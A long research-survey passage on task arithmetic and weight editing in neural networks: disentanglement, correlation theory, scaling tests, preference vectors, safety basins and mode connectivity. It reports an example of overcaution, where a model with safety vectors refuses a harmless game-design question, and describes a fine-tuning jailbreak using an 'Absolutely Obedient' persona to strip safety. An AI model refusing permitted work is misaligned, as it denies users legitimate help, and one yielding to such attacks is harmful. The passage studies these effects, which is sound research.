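One early explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the expansion stays accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), using three CLIP models and the eight image tasks from the 2022 work. They fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way and put the task vectors into the right-hand side of the expansion to get a linearised version of each network. On single tasks, the linearised versions did much worse than the fine-tuned networks. The two would have performed about equally well if fine-tuning had stayed within the linear range.

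Addition might still have relied only on the linear part of each vector's effect. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight vectors in both versions, choosing the best scale for each. They also subtracted vectors one at a time, keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. The results below are for the CLIP model ViT-B/32.

| Version | Accuracy with eight vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Target accuracy after subtraction |
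|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Real network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linearised before fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

The drop from 71.4% to 57.1% rules out the linear explanation for this model, because addition must have used nonlinear effects. In the much larger ViT-L/14, the drop was from 85.1% to 75.2%. But the linearised version kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after addition, and it lost more accuracy on a task when that task's vector was subtracted. This suggests its vectors interfered less, even though each was weaker. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly, as in the last row, recovered most of the lost strength.

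The test covers only image classifiers. Yoshida and colleagues cite reports that fine-tuning large pre-trained networks often stays close to linear, so the expansion may be more accurate for some language models than it was for CLIP.

### Weight disentanglement

Since addition worked without linearity, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the condition it does need. They give each task t a set of inputs D_t, such as all photographs of cars, and assume that these sets do not overlap. A network has the task arithmetic property if, for every choice of scales within some range,

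f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ0 + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t,

and the output equals f(x; θ0) when x is in none of the sets. On car photographs, then, the model with all eight vectors gives the same output as the model with the car vector alone. On an unrelated photograph it gives the same output as the base model.

They call a network weight disentangled if its output splits into separate parts,

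f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T),

where each g_t is zero outside D_t and g₀ is zero inside all of the sets. This is equivalent to the task arithmetic property. Each part can depend on its scale in any way, so disentanglement makes vectors independent without making their effects proportional to α. It also doesn't imply that a vector is any good at its own task.

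To measure departures from this ideal for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the disentanglement error

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁ + P₂,

where P₁ is the share of the first task's inputs on which the model with both vectors predicts a different label from the model with only the first, and P₂ is the corresponding share for the second task. If the second vector changes 10% of the labels on the first task and the first vector changes 5% on the second, the error is 0.15. The general definition allows other measures of distance between outputs.

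In ViT-B/32, the error was low near θ0 and grew when the scales exceeded 1. At α₁ = α₂ = 0 the error is zero by construction, because all the models are the base model. But the error also stayed low at scales large enough for the vectors to have their intended effect, which fits the common experience that the best scale is below 1.

Pre-training appears to produce weight disentanglement. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialised ViT-B/32, it reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 5.3%. A common starting point was therefore not enough to make the vectors additive. They also found signs that the pre-trained CLIP model responds to different kinds of images through different directions in weight space. Linearised fine-tuning on satellite images moves the weights along gradients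 for satellite images, so it has little effect on car photographs if the gradients for the two are nearly orthogonal. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that researchers still don't know how the pre-training data and algorithm produce disentanglement.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not preserve enough disentanglement for many vectors to work together at full strength. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) added the eight ViT-B/32 vectors with every scale at 1 and got 32.0% accuracy, worse than the base model. Tuning the scale raised it to 73.5%, compared with 90.9% for eight separate models. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports low disentanglement error over a wider range of scales when training changes only the attention layers,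 which move information between parts of the input. But when Porrello and colleagues added eight vectors of that kind at full strength, accuracy was 22.5%. Low error for pairs of vectors may be a poor predictor of how well eight work together.

Researchers can train models for disentanglement. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tune a linearised model with a penalty on the squared size of τᵀ∇f(x; θ0) for inputs from the other tasks. Porrello and colleagues replace those inputs with a compact summary that other developers can share, and reach 85.8% with every scale set to 1. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, update only the weights that have the least influence on the output, and these were much the same for every task they tried. The gains are smaller on language tasks. Porrello and colleagues improved the combined accuracy of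 T5 on six text classification tasks from 75.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.7%, while separate models reached 85.9%.

### Concepts that apply to almost any input

Photographs of cars and of handwritten digits form separate sets, but the questions that involve honesty and those that involve harmfulness overlap. Most questions, such as one about the safe dose of a drug, call for an answer that is both honest and harmless.

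The definition breaks down on such inputs. Suppose x belongs to both D₁ and D₂. The model with both vectors would then have to match the model with only the first vector and also the model with only the second, at every pair of scales. Setting α₂ = 0 gives

f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁) = f(x; θ0),

so the first vector can have no effect on x. By the same argument, neither can the second. If two concepts apply to every input, the only vectors that satisfy the property for both are vectors that do nothing.

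Restricting each set to the data used for fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because a concept vector is supposed to generalise beyond its training data. In the toxicity experiment, D would be the high-scoring comments from Civil Comments, and disentanglement would require the model to behave like the base model on everything else. The prompt used to test for toxic text was not one of those comments, so the drop in toxicity that made the experiment a success would count as a failure of disentanglement.

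Vectors in language models also appear to overlap in what they change. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the performance lost in merging fine-tuned language models to an instruction-following component that the vectors share. Almost every prompt contains instructions, so no division of the inputs could keep that component separate.

The guarantee therefore survives for narrow skills with recognisable inputs, and for a behaviour that only matters on a limited set of prompts. For broad concepts, a weaker condition would have to allow two vectors to affect the same answer. One candidate is that their effects add up, which means that the interaction

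f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) − f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁) − f(x; θ0 + α₂τ₂) + f(x; θ0)

is close to zero. Take the neuron with weights (2, 3) and an input of 1, so that its output is 6. Raising the first weight by 1 gives 9, raising the second by 1 gives 8, and raising both gives 12. The interaction is 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1, because the two changes together add 6 where separately they add 3 and 2. A small interaction lets a developer predict the combined model from the two single ones. It doesn't show that either vector is specific, since the two-feature model has no interaction at all and still confuses harm with lists.

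A second candidate test separates the concepts by what is measured in the output. A harmlessness vector would pass if adding it lowered a harm score and left an honesty score about the same, even on the same prompts. This tests specificity on pairs of behaviours, so it depends on the quality of both scores. The average honesty score can also stay the same while the model becomes more honest on some prompts and less honest on others.

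Yoshida's and Porrello's measures could supply a third condition because they vary by degree. For each of two tasks, Yoshida and colleagues average the squared size of τᵀ∇f(x; θ0) over the task's inputs, where τ is the other task's vector. In ViT-B/32, task pairs with smaller values tended to keep more of their accuracy after addition (correlation −0.80). Porrello and colleagues measure representation drift, the squared change in a model's last-layer activations on one task when another task's vector is added. In a linearised model, this drift grows with the square of the vector's scale. Both measures need a set of inputs on which the vector should have no effect. Ordinary requests about cooking or grammar might serve for a harmlessness vector, but it is harder to think of suitable prompts for an honesty vector.

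All three conditions can be tested, but a test covers only the prompts, scales and combinations tried. Disentanglement, where it holds, applies to every combination of scales in its range.

### How correlation decides the result

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study related tasks in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, with every digit coloured red or green. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. The second task was also to tell odd from even, but it had three versions with different colouring. In one, colour was unrelated to the answer. In another, 90% of the digits followed the first task's colour pattern, and in the third, 95% followed the opposite pattern.

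They then built models with weights θ0 + τ₁ + ατ₂ and searched for the scale α that best preserved both tasks, and the α that best removed the second task while preserving the first. Each pair of accuracies below lists the first task's accuracy, then the second's.

| Colours in the second task | Best α for keeping both | Accuracies | Best α for removing the second | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
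| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8%, 88.4% | −0.6 | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Same pattern | 0.2 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 0 | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Opposite pattern | 0.6 | 79.5%, 62.5% | −1.0 | 94.2%, 5.0% |

When the colours were unrelated, both operations worked. With the same pattern, the model could do both tasks, but no scale removed one task without also removing the other. With the opposite pattern, no scale let the model do both tasks.

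The intended concept was the same throughout, so only colour determined whether the vectors helped or hindered each other. The last column suggests that the models had learned to classify digits by colour. A model that ignored shape and called every red digit odd would score 95% on the first task and 50%, 90% and 5% on the three versions of the second, almost exactly as in the table. Forgetting does not explain the 5.0%, because a model that had forgotten how to tell odd from even would guess and score about 50%. Someone who knew only that both vectors came from training on odd and even digits would not have predicted these results.

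Li and colleagues prove results that match this. In their theory, each task has one token pattern that determines the answer, and the correlation ρ between two tasks' patterns ranges from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

- **Addition:** if ρ is zero or positive, the combined model does well on both tasks when α ≥ 1 − ρ + β, where β is a small constant, provided that α is not too large. If ρ is negative, they find no scale that works for both.
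- **Negation:** if ρ is zero or negative, subtracting a suitable amount of the second vector removes the second task and keeps the first. If ρ is positive, they prove this only for tasks that are not too similar, and only for values of α between zero and a small positive number, which means hardly adding the second vector in the first place.
- **New tasks:** a combination of vectors for unrelated tasks can solve a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with theirs, if the scales meet certain lower and upper bounds.

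In the digit experiment, the correlation estimated from the models' outputs was 0.164 for unrelated colours and 0.891 for the same pattern. The theorem requires scales of at least about 0.84 and 0.11 respectively, and the best scales, 1.4 and 0.2, satisfy this. In a separate test of new tasks, adding one vector at 1.2 and subtracting another at 0.6 scored 91.7% on a third colour pattern. The two vectors alone scored 88.1% and 45.1%.

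Li and colleagues also tested negation on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. If harmful and useful behaviour are correlated as the two Harry Potter books are, subtracting one would damage the other, which is why the overlap between safety and utility updates matters.

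The theorems apply to a transformer with one layer and one attention head that chooses between two labels. The correct label depends only on whether one token pattern outnumbers its opposite. A large language model has dozens of layers and chooses among many thousands of tokens, and no single pattern marks an answer as honest. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning starts from random weights, the setting in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition failed in real image models. It can explain how correlation affects task arithmetic, but it doesn't explain what pre-training contributes.

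### Separate features and orthogonal weights

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain what property of a pre-trained model makes disentanglement possible. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a feature and lists the features that affect the model's output on each task's inputs. A model has task-feature specialization if the lists for different tasks share no features.

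Their proof that this is sufficient starts from the first-order expansion. The effect of task B's vector on an input x from task A is a sum over features,

Σ_k (τ_B)_kᵀ ∇_{w_k} f(x; θ0),

where w_k is the column for feature k and (τ_B)_k is the change that training on B made to it. If task B does not use feature k, training on B hardly changes that column, so the first factor is close to zero. If B does use it, A does not, so the gradient on x is close to zero. Every term in the sum vanishes, and the vector for B has no effect on A.

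Specialization also makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal if we further assume that the inputs to each layer are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. Liu and colleagues describe orthogonality as a consequence and possible sign of specialization, and say it does not cause disentanglement. In a pre-trained CLIP model, they found that the angles between columns clustered sharply around 90 degrees.

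Orthogonality is weak evidence of specialization, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. Liu and colleagues argue from Bayes' theorem that observing orthogonality must raise the probability of specialization. Their formula divides the old probability of specialization by the overall probability of seeing orthogonal columns. If the latter is 0.95, a 10% belief in specialization rises to only 10.5%.

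The other assumptions are also hard for a language model to meet. The proof needs the expansion to hold throughout fine-tuning, and it did not for CLIP. The normalisation layers in most language models rescale each token's activations without removing the correlations between them. Above all, honesty and harmlessness would have to depend on entirely different features, but a model presumably needs many of the same features to understand a question, whichever concept is involved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that specialization rarely holds in practice.

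They therefore add a penalty to fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal and of unit length. By a second theorem, this reduces interference even when tasks share features. The theorem assumes that the gradients for a task's inputs point in similar directions, and that the updates for different tasks are oriented like independent random draws. The second assumption is doubtful for related behaviours, which may have similar updates.

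With eight vectors added to ViT-B/32, the penalty raised accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% and the share of single-task accuracy retained from 77.6% to 93.9%. These figures imply that the accuracy of the single-task models fell from about 91% (70.3/77.6) to about 78% (73.4/93.9), so much of the apparent gain in independence came from vectors that had learned less.

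## What interpolation and extrapolation can show

The usual way to validate a weight difference is to add it to a model at several scales, α, and measure the named behaviour each time. For an ordinary task vector, training has already fixed the behaviour at α = 0 and α = 1, so a smooth rise in toxicity between them shows little about whether the vector represents toxicity, though researchers often conclude that it does. Negative scales, scales above 1 and tests of other behaviours can show more, as long as the experimenters can distinguish a change in behaviour from damage to the model.

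### Scales between 0 and 1

Since α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model by construction, the curve in the 2022 toxicity experiment would have to run from 4.8% to 57% whatever the vector represents. It would also have to pass through the values in between, because a network's output probabilities change continuously with its weights. The test can only show whether something goes wrong between the endpoints, such as a loss barrier.

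A high correlation between the scale α and a behaviour does not show that the behaviour changes gradually. Suppose a behaviour is absent at scales from 0 to 0.4 and fully present from 0.5 to 1. Measured in steps of 0.1, its correlation with α is 0.87, although it has no intermediate levels. The correlations above 0.9 that Sun and colleagues found for personality vectors are only slightly higher. They also found that above α = 1, the traits became more extreme than in the fine-tuned models. This result is more informative, because no training run had produced those weights.

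A formal guarantee about loss along the path between two models doesn't help much either. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the weights of a model trained to follow instructions with those of a model trained to reason at length. It argues that the loss of any mixture is at most the larger of the two models' losses, plus a small constant. This limits how badly the mixture can predict text, but it doesn't determine which behaviours the mixture will have.

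The two-feature vector (0.5, 0.5) passes the interpolation test even though half of it responds to the list format. At scale α, the score of a harmful list equals α, so the correlation between scale and score is 1.

### A ranking of the tests

The same vector passes most of the harder tests too. The table lists them from most to least informative about the concept.

| Test | Result for the two-feature vector | What a good result makes unlikely |
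|---|---|---|
| Unseen forms of the behaviour | Fails: harmful prose rises half as much as harmful lists | The vector depends on the format or topic of its training data |
| Unrelated behaviours | Fails: harmless lists also rise half as much | The vector changes many behaviours at once |
| Transfer to another checkpoint | Passes | The effect needs one exact set of weights |
| Negative scales | Passes | The effect is only damage |
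| Scales above 1 | Passes | The effect stops at the trained model |
| Random vectors matched in norm, layer by layer | Passes | Any change of that size would do the same |
| Scales between 0 and 1 | Passes | The model breaks down between the two ends |

The model is linear, so adding the vector raises the score of a harmful list by 1 from any starting weights, and subtracting it lowers the score by 1. No other vector of the same length, random or not, raises the score more. An experimenter would discover the confound only by trying harmful prose or harmless lists. These two tests come first because a confound that is always present in the training data can go undetected in all the others.

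Transfer ranks third because it tests the vector on a different model. A vector that works only at θ0 may depend on a quirk of those weights, like the vector that left one artificial neuron's output unchanged but reversed the sign of another's. Transfer can't rule out a confound, though, because a confound can transfer as easily as a concept.

Negative scales help to separate a directed effect from damage. If S(α) is the behaviour score at scale α, it splits into two parts:

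- the part that reverses with the sign of the vector, [S(α) − S(−α)]/2
- the part that doesn't, [S(α) + S(−α)]/2 − S(0).

General damage tends to appear in the non-reversing part, since moving far enough in either direction harms a model. Both parts are needed because they can cancel. In the artificial neuron with output 6 + 3α − 3α², the reversing part is 3 and the non-reversing part is −3 at α = 1, so the vector seems to have no effect. The split is less useful when a score is close to its limit. For example, a toxic rate of 4.8% can rise by 50 percentage points but can fall by at most 4.8.

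### The Preference Vector study

Liang and colleagues ran one of the fuller tests of scale. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each base model on general instructions, then ran DPO with the original and the swapped labels to make the two contrastive vectors, φ_helpful and φ_harmless. They added these back with separate scales:

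θ_new = θ_base + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless.

In Llama-3.1-8B, scaling the two vectors by every combination of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 changed both scores smoothly in the intended directions, and negative scales reversed the effects. A finer grid from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, in which increasing one vector's scale did not always improve the other's score. When both scales were equal, performance peaked near 1, and the model kept its accuracy on commonsense questions over a reasonable range of scales.

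This is better evidence than interpolation along a task vector, because adding φ_helpful at scale 1 does not reproduce a trained model. It gives θ_base + τ₊ − τ₋, where τ₊ and τ₋ are the task vectors from the two opposite runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was −0.711. If they are equally long, φ_helpful is √(2 + 2 × 0.711) ≈ 1.85 times the length of either, so scale 1 moves the model almost twice as far as either training run did.

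The extra length also makes another result harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.454 for helpfulness and 1.265 for harmlessness with only the two vectors trained towards good behaviour, and 2.003 and 3.250 with the full contrastive vectors. Liang and colleagues take this to show that the opposite runs also contribute to the improvement. Some of the gain may instead come from the longer step, and a comparison at equal length would separate the two explanations.

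The main weakness is that the models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness were trained on the training split of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used to produce the vectors. If the human raters tended to prefer a certain length or tone, the vectors and the scores could both reflect that preference. A smooth curve would then show agreement with the dataset's labels, including their biases.

Liang and colleagues added three checks that don't have this problem. For each quality, they collected 900 prompts, two thirds of them from other datasets, and asked GPT-4o to rate the answers from 1 to 10. With both vectors at scale 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.09 for helpfulness, the highest of the five methods. It scored 8.04 for harmlessness, behind two reinforcement learning methods that scored 8.60 and 8.44.

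The second check was Perspective API, an automatic scorer for harmful language. It gave the vector model 0.047, and scores for the five models ranged from 0.046 to 0.069. But it ranked the two reinforcement learning models as the most harmful, while GPT-4o ranked them as the least. A likely reason is that Perspective API reacts to abusive wording and can miss dangerous instructions written politely. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about harmlessness in the sense the vectors were meant to capture.

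In the third check, student volunteers ranked answers from four methods without knowing which was which. The vector model beat the alternatives in 77.5% of comparisons for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness. This is the most independent evidence, though it covers only 100 sampled questions.

All three checks compare finished models from different methods, and none includes the model without its vectors or at any scale other than 1. The checks support the claim that the method produces a good assistant, but the evidence for the shape of the curve comes only from the scorers trained on the same dataset.

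Liang and colleagues also tested other behaviours, and the results were less clear-cut. They made a vector for honesty and added it to Llama-3.2-3B.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Psychological support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless and honest | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |

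The honesty vector raised helpfulness by 0.88, not far short of the 1.14 from the helpful and harmless vectors together. Those two vectors also improved psychological support, which they weren't trained for. Better answers may well be more honest, helpful and supportive at once, but it is hard to identify a vector that improves all three with only one of them.

In one printed example, the vectors had the less welcome side effect of making the model avoid the subject of crime even where nobody could be harmed. A user asked how to design escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store, and the model with both vectors refused, ruling out "any form of cruel behaviour, simulated or otherwise".

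### Going beyond the trained model

Applying a weight difference at a scale above 1 tests whether a behaviour keeps growing past the point where training stopped. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve open models that had gone through SFT and then DPO or reinforcement learning. They applied the weight difference between the two stages at scales from 1.1 to 1.5, choosing the scale with a separate reward model. Every model improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

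Zheng and colleagues explain the gain with a first-order expansion. If Ω(θ) is the quality that training was meant to improve and Δθ is the weight difference, then a short step beyond the trained weights θ1 gives

Ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ1) + α ∇Ω(θ1) · Δθ,

where α is the amount added beyond the trained model. Quality improves if the last term is positive, which means that training stopped before quality had peaked along this line. A rise above scale 1 is therefore partly a fact about when training stopped. A fall isn't strong evidence against the concept reading either, because a vector can represent the right concept and still overshoot.

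Extrapolation also amplifies confounds such as answer length. GPT-4, the judge in AlpacaEval, tends to rate long answers higher, and AlpacaEval has a second score that corrects for this. On the corrected score, the gains were 0.3 to 4.5 points. The model with the largest uncorrected gain, 10.1 points, gained 2.4 points after correction.

Zheng and colleagues traced part of this to the data in a controlled experiment. They trained the same SFT model on different shares of one preference dataset, in which preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. As they increased the scale, the reward rose to a peak and then fell. The model trained on 20% of the data reached the highest reward. With 40%, even a small extrapolation made the answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. They concluded that the weight difference probably reflected the answers' length as well as their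 quality. They could detect this confound because they recorded length alongside reward, whereas a reward curve alone would have shown only that the best scale had changed.

Whether the method works also depends on how the two models are related. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through its SFT version lowered the reward. Extrapolating with two separately trained models gave no benefit when they shared a base, and led to collapse when their bases differed. The difference between two models can therefore be a poor direction to extend even if the second model behaves better than the first.

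Safety vectors can behave even less predictably. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They split the resulting weight change into components ordered by size and added extra copies of the largest ones, hoping to make the model's safety harder to remove. They attacked each version by fine-tuning it on ten examples with instructions to be an "Absolutely Obedient" agent. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that received a fully unsafe answer, averaged over three runs.

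| Extra amount added | Six largest components | 100 largest components | Whole difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.6 | 77.0 | 51.0 |
| 0.75 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 85.7 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 7.3 | 84.7 |
| 1.25 | 42.3 | 37.6 | not tested |

None of the curves declines steadily and then levels off. Testing only 0.5 would suggest that the whole difference protects the model and that its six largest components make it more vulnerable, while testing only 1 would suggest the opposite. Some of this is noise, since the three runs averaging 42.3 were 12, 38 and 77. But with 100 components, the runs were 12, 5 and 5 at 1, and 35, 33 and 45 at 1.25, so the reversal there is probably real. These figures measure resistance to a later attack, which is a harder test than behaviour straight after the edit.

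### Random directions and safety basins

The random vector in the 2022 toxicity experiment had no effect, and later work on larger models suggests that this is normal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how many of 80 harmful requests the models failed to refuse. They rescaled each layer of the random vector to the norm of that layer's weights, so a scaling factor of α = 0.1 changed each layer by 10% of its norm. Safety hardly changed near the original model, in a region they call a safety basin. Beyond a certain distance, it collapsed abruptly.

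The way refusal is measured partly explains the step. Suppose the log-odds that a model begins with a refusal fall steadily from 4 to −1 as the scale rises from 0 to 0.5. The probability of refusing is then 98% at 0, 73% at 0.3 and 27% at 0.5. Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so this model would switch from always refusing to always complying at 0.4, and the score would change suddenly even though the model changed gradually. The width of a basin also depends on the chosen cutoff. *AsFT* (2025) explicitly defines the basin as the region where attack success stays below a threshold.

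In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they marked generated answers right or wrong, but scores based on probabilities changed smoothly. Peng and colleagues had thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because scores on algebra, history and policy questions changed gradually. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that the threshold between right and wrong answers is not the whole explanation for the basins, since within a basin a model often words its solution differently and still reaches the right answer.

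The same work shows how weak a control the random vector is. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. When Chen and colleagues moved the model along the weight change from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, performance declined sooner than it did along random directions of the same norm. Ten steps of training on harmful examples gave a direction that quickly destroyed safety but left mathematics and coding intact. Along the worst direction they could find, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tested.

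A single random draw can also mislead in the other direction. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that some random changes to a large pre-trained model substantially improve its performance on a particular task, and that the changes that help one task most tend to hurt others. Most draws may therefore have little effect, while the best of many may appear specialised for one task. An experimenter should draw many matched random vectors and report the range of their effects, especially if the named vector's scale was chosen as the best of several.

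Even a real improvement may have a simple cause. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the weights frozen and added a fixed random number to each token's score before the model chose its next token. This recovered, and sometimes exceeded, the gains from random weight changes. Part of the effect of a weight vector for harmlessness might likewise come from making words such as "No" or "cannot" more likely in any context. Adding a fixed bonus to those words' scores in the base model would be an easy way to test this.

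### Damage that looks like success

In the toxicity experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced toxic output to 0%, but the model's perplexity of more than ten billion showed that it was producing gibberish. The texts' average toxicity score was also 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model, even though none of them counted as toxic. Gradient ascent also damaged image models. It cut the largest CLIP model's accuracy to 3.9% on the target tasks, but also to 16.3% on ImageNet.

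The extrapolated safety models from LoX show milder stages of damage. With the six largest components of the weight difference extrapolated at a coefficient of 1.25, the model answered a request for a fake news story designed to incite racial hatred with "No", and a request to teach identity theft with "No such thing." At 1.5, it answered the identity theft request with "Your post will be checked for soreness". A judge looking for harmful content would pass all three answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, helpfulness fell from 2.08 before extrapolation to 1.79 at 1.25 and 1.63 at 1.5. Extrapolating the whole difference at 1.25 lowered it to 1.53.

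Damage can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the measure. Peng and colleagues searched answers for typical refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a successful attack, so gibberish made the model look unsafe. The same detector could also make a model look safer than it was. When they gave the pre-trained Llama-2 the chat model's prompt format, it often repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal. They found similar basins with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, so the basins don't depend on this detector alone.

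Checking fluency can reveal severe damage but can miss other damage. At α = −0.25 along one random direction, Llama-2 solved a simple sum correctly and then began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but answered that the sum lacked necessary information. At −0.5 and 0.5, it wrote nonsense. Perplexity stayed low until the magnitude of α passed about 0.4, so a perplexity check would have detected only the damage at −0.5 and 0.5.

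Random vectors matched in size are more useful here than as evidence for a concept, because they show how much damage to expect from a change of that size. In the largest CLIP model, a random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount as subtracting the task vectors. On the target tasks, the random vector lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 points for subtraction.

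## Linear mode connectivity and shared mechanisms

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between their weights. Every weight difference defines a straight line between two models. A task vector joins the base model to the fine-tuned model, and a contrastive weight difference joins a model trained against a behaviour to one trained towards it. Low loss along the line does not by itself show that the two models work in the same way, or that the vector between them represents something coherent. Connectivity means only that the loss hardly changes along the line, whereas a concept vector is supposed to change the model's behaviour.

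### Loss barriers and convexity gaps

The loss barrier between models A and B is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the end losses are 0.2 and 0.3 and the loss at the midpoint is 0.6. The weighted average at the midpoint is 0.25, so the excess there is 0.35. If no other point has a larger excess, the barrier is 0.35.

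Some papers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses at every point. This gives the same result at the midpoint, but it can produce a small barrier even when the loss never rises above the higher end loss. For example, if the loss climbed steadily from 0.2 to 0.3, the barrier would be 0.05 with the plain average and zero with the weighted one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also requires the end losses to be comparable. Without that condition, a good model and a bad one could count as connected.

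A barrier of zero can hide a bump in the middle of the line. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, no point exceeds the ends, so the barrier is zero. Yet someone moving from the second point to the fourth would have to cross a rise of 0.2. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, define the convexity gap to catch such cases. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

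CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of B(γθ_A + (1 − γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1 − β)θ_B),

where β and γ also run from 0 to 1. In the example, the convexity gap is 0.2.

### Why models from one checkpoint are often connected

Frankle and colleagues traced linear connectivity to shared training in 2020. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) recounts. If the copies separated after an early phase of shared training, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the final models. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with image classifiers. The later the copies separated, the lower the loss along the line between them, and the shared phase could be short relative to the whole of training. Even where the loss was flat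 along a line, its curvature varied, so models with equal loss on the same line can differ in how sensitive they are to further changes in their weights.

Fine-tuning two models from one pre-trained checkpoint resembles splitting a training run in two very late. Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights were linearly connected. Models trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

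*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports similar results for fine-tuning seeds. It tests 11 points on the line between two seeds of the same fine-tuning recipe for an encoder that makes decisions in a single pass. In one pair, accuracy dipped 0.7 percentage points below the average of the two endpoints. In another, general accuracy dipped 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error, and accuracy on the specialist skill stayed between 82.3% and 86.0%.

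A shared training history is therefore enough to explain why the loss stays flat along the line between many pairs of models. *Task Vector Descent* adds that large language models have far more weights than they need, which also makes connectivity more likely but doesn't guarantee it for any particular pair of fine-tuned models.

### Permutations and other symmetries

A barrier can also separate two models that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each with an incoming weight u, an outgoing weight v and output v · ReLU(ux). In model A, the first unit has weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and the second has (−1, −1), so the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Model B has the same units in the opposite order and also computes x. Halfway between them every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. With a loss of ½(f(x) − x)² and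 an input of 1, the barrier is 0.5. Reordering B's units to match A's makes the weights identical and removes the barrier.

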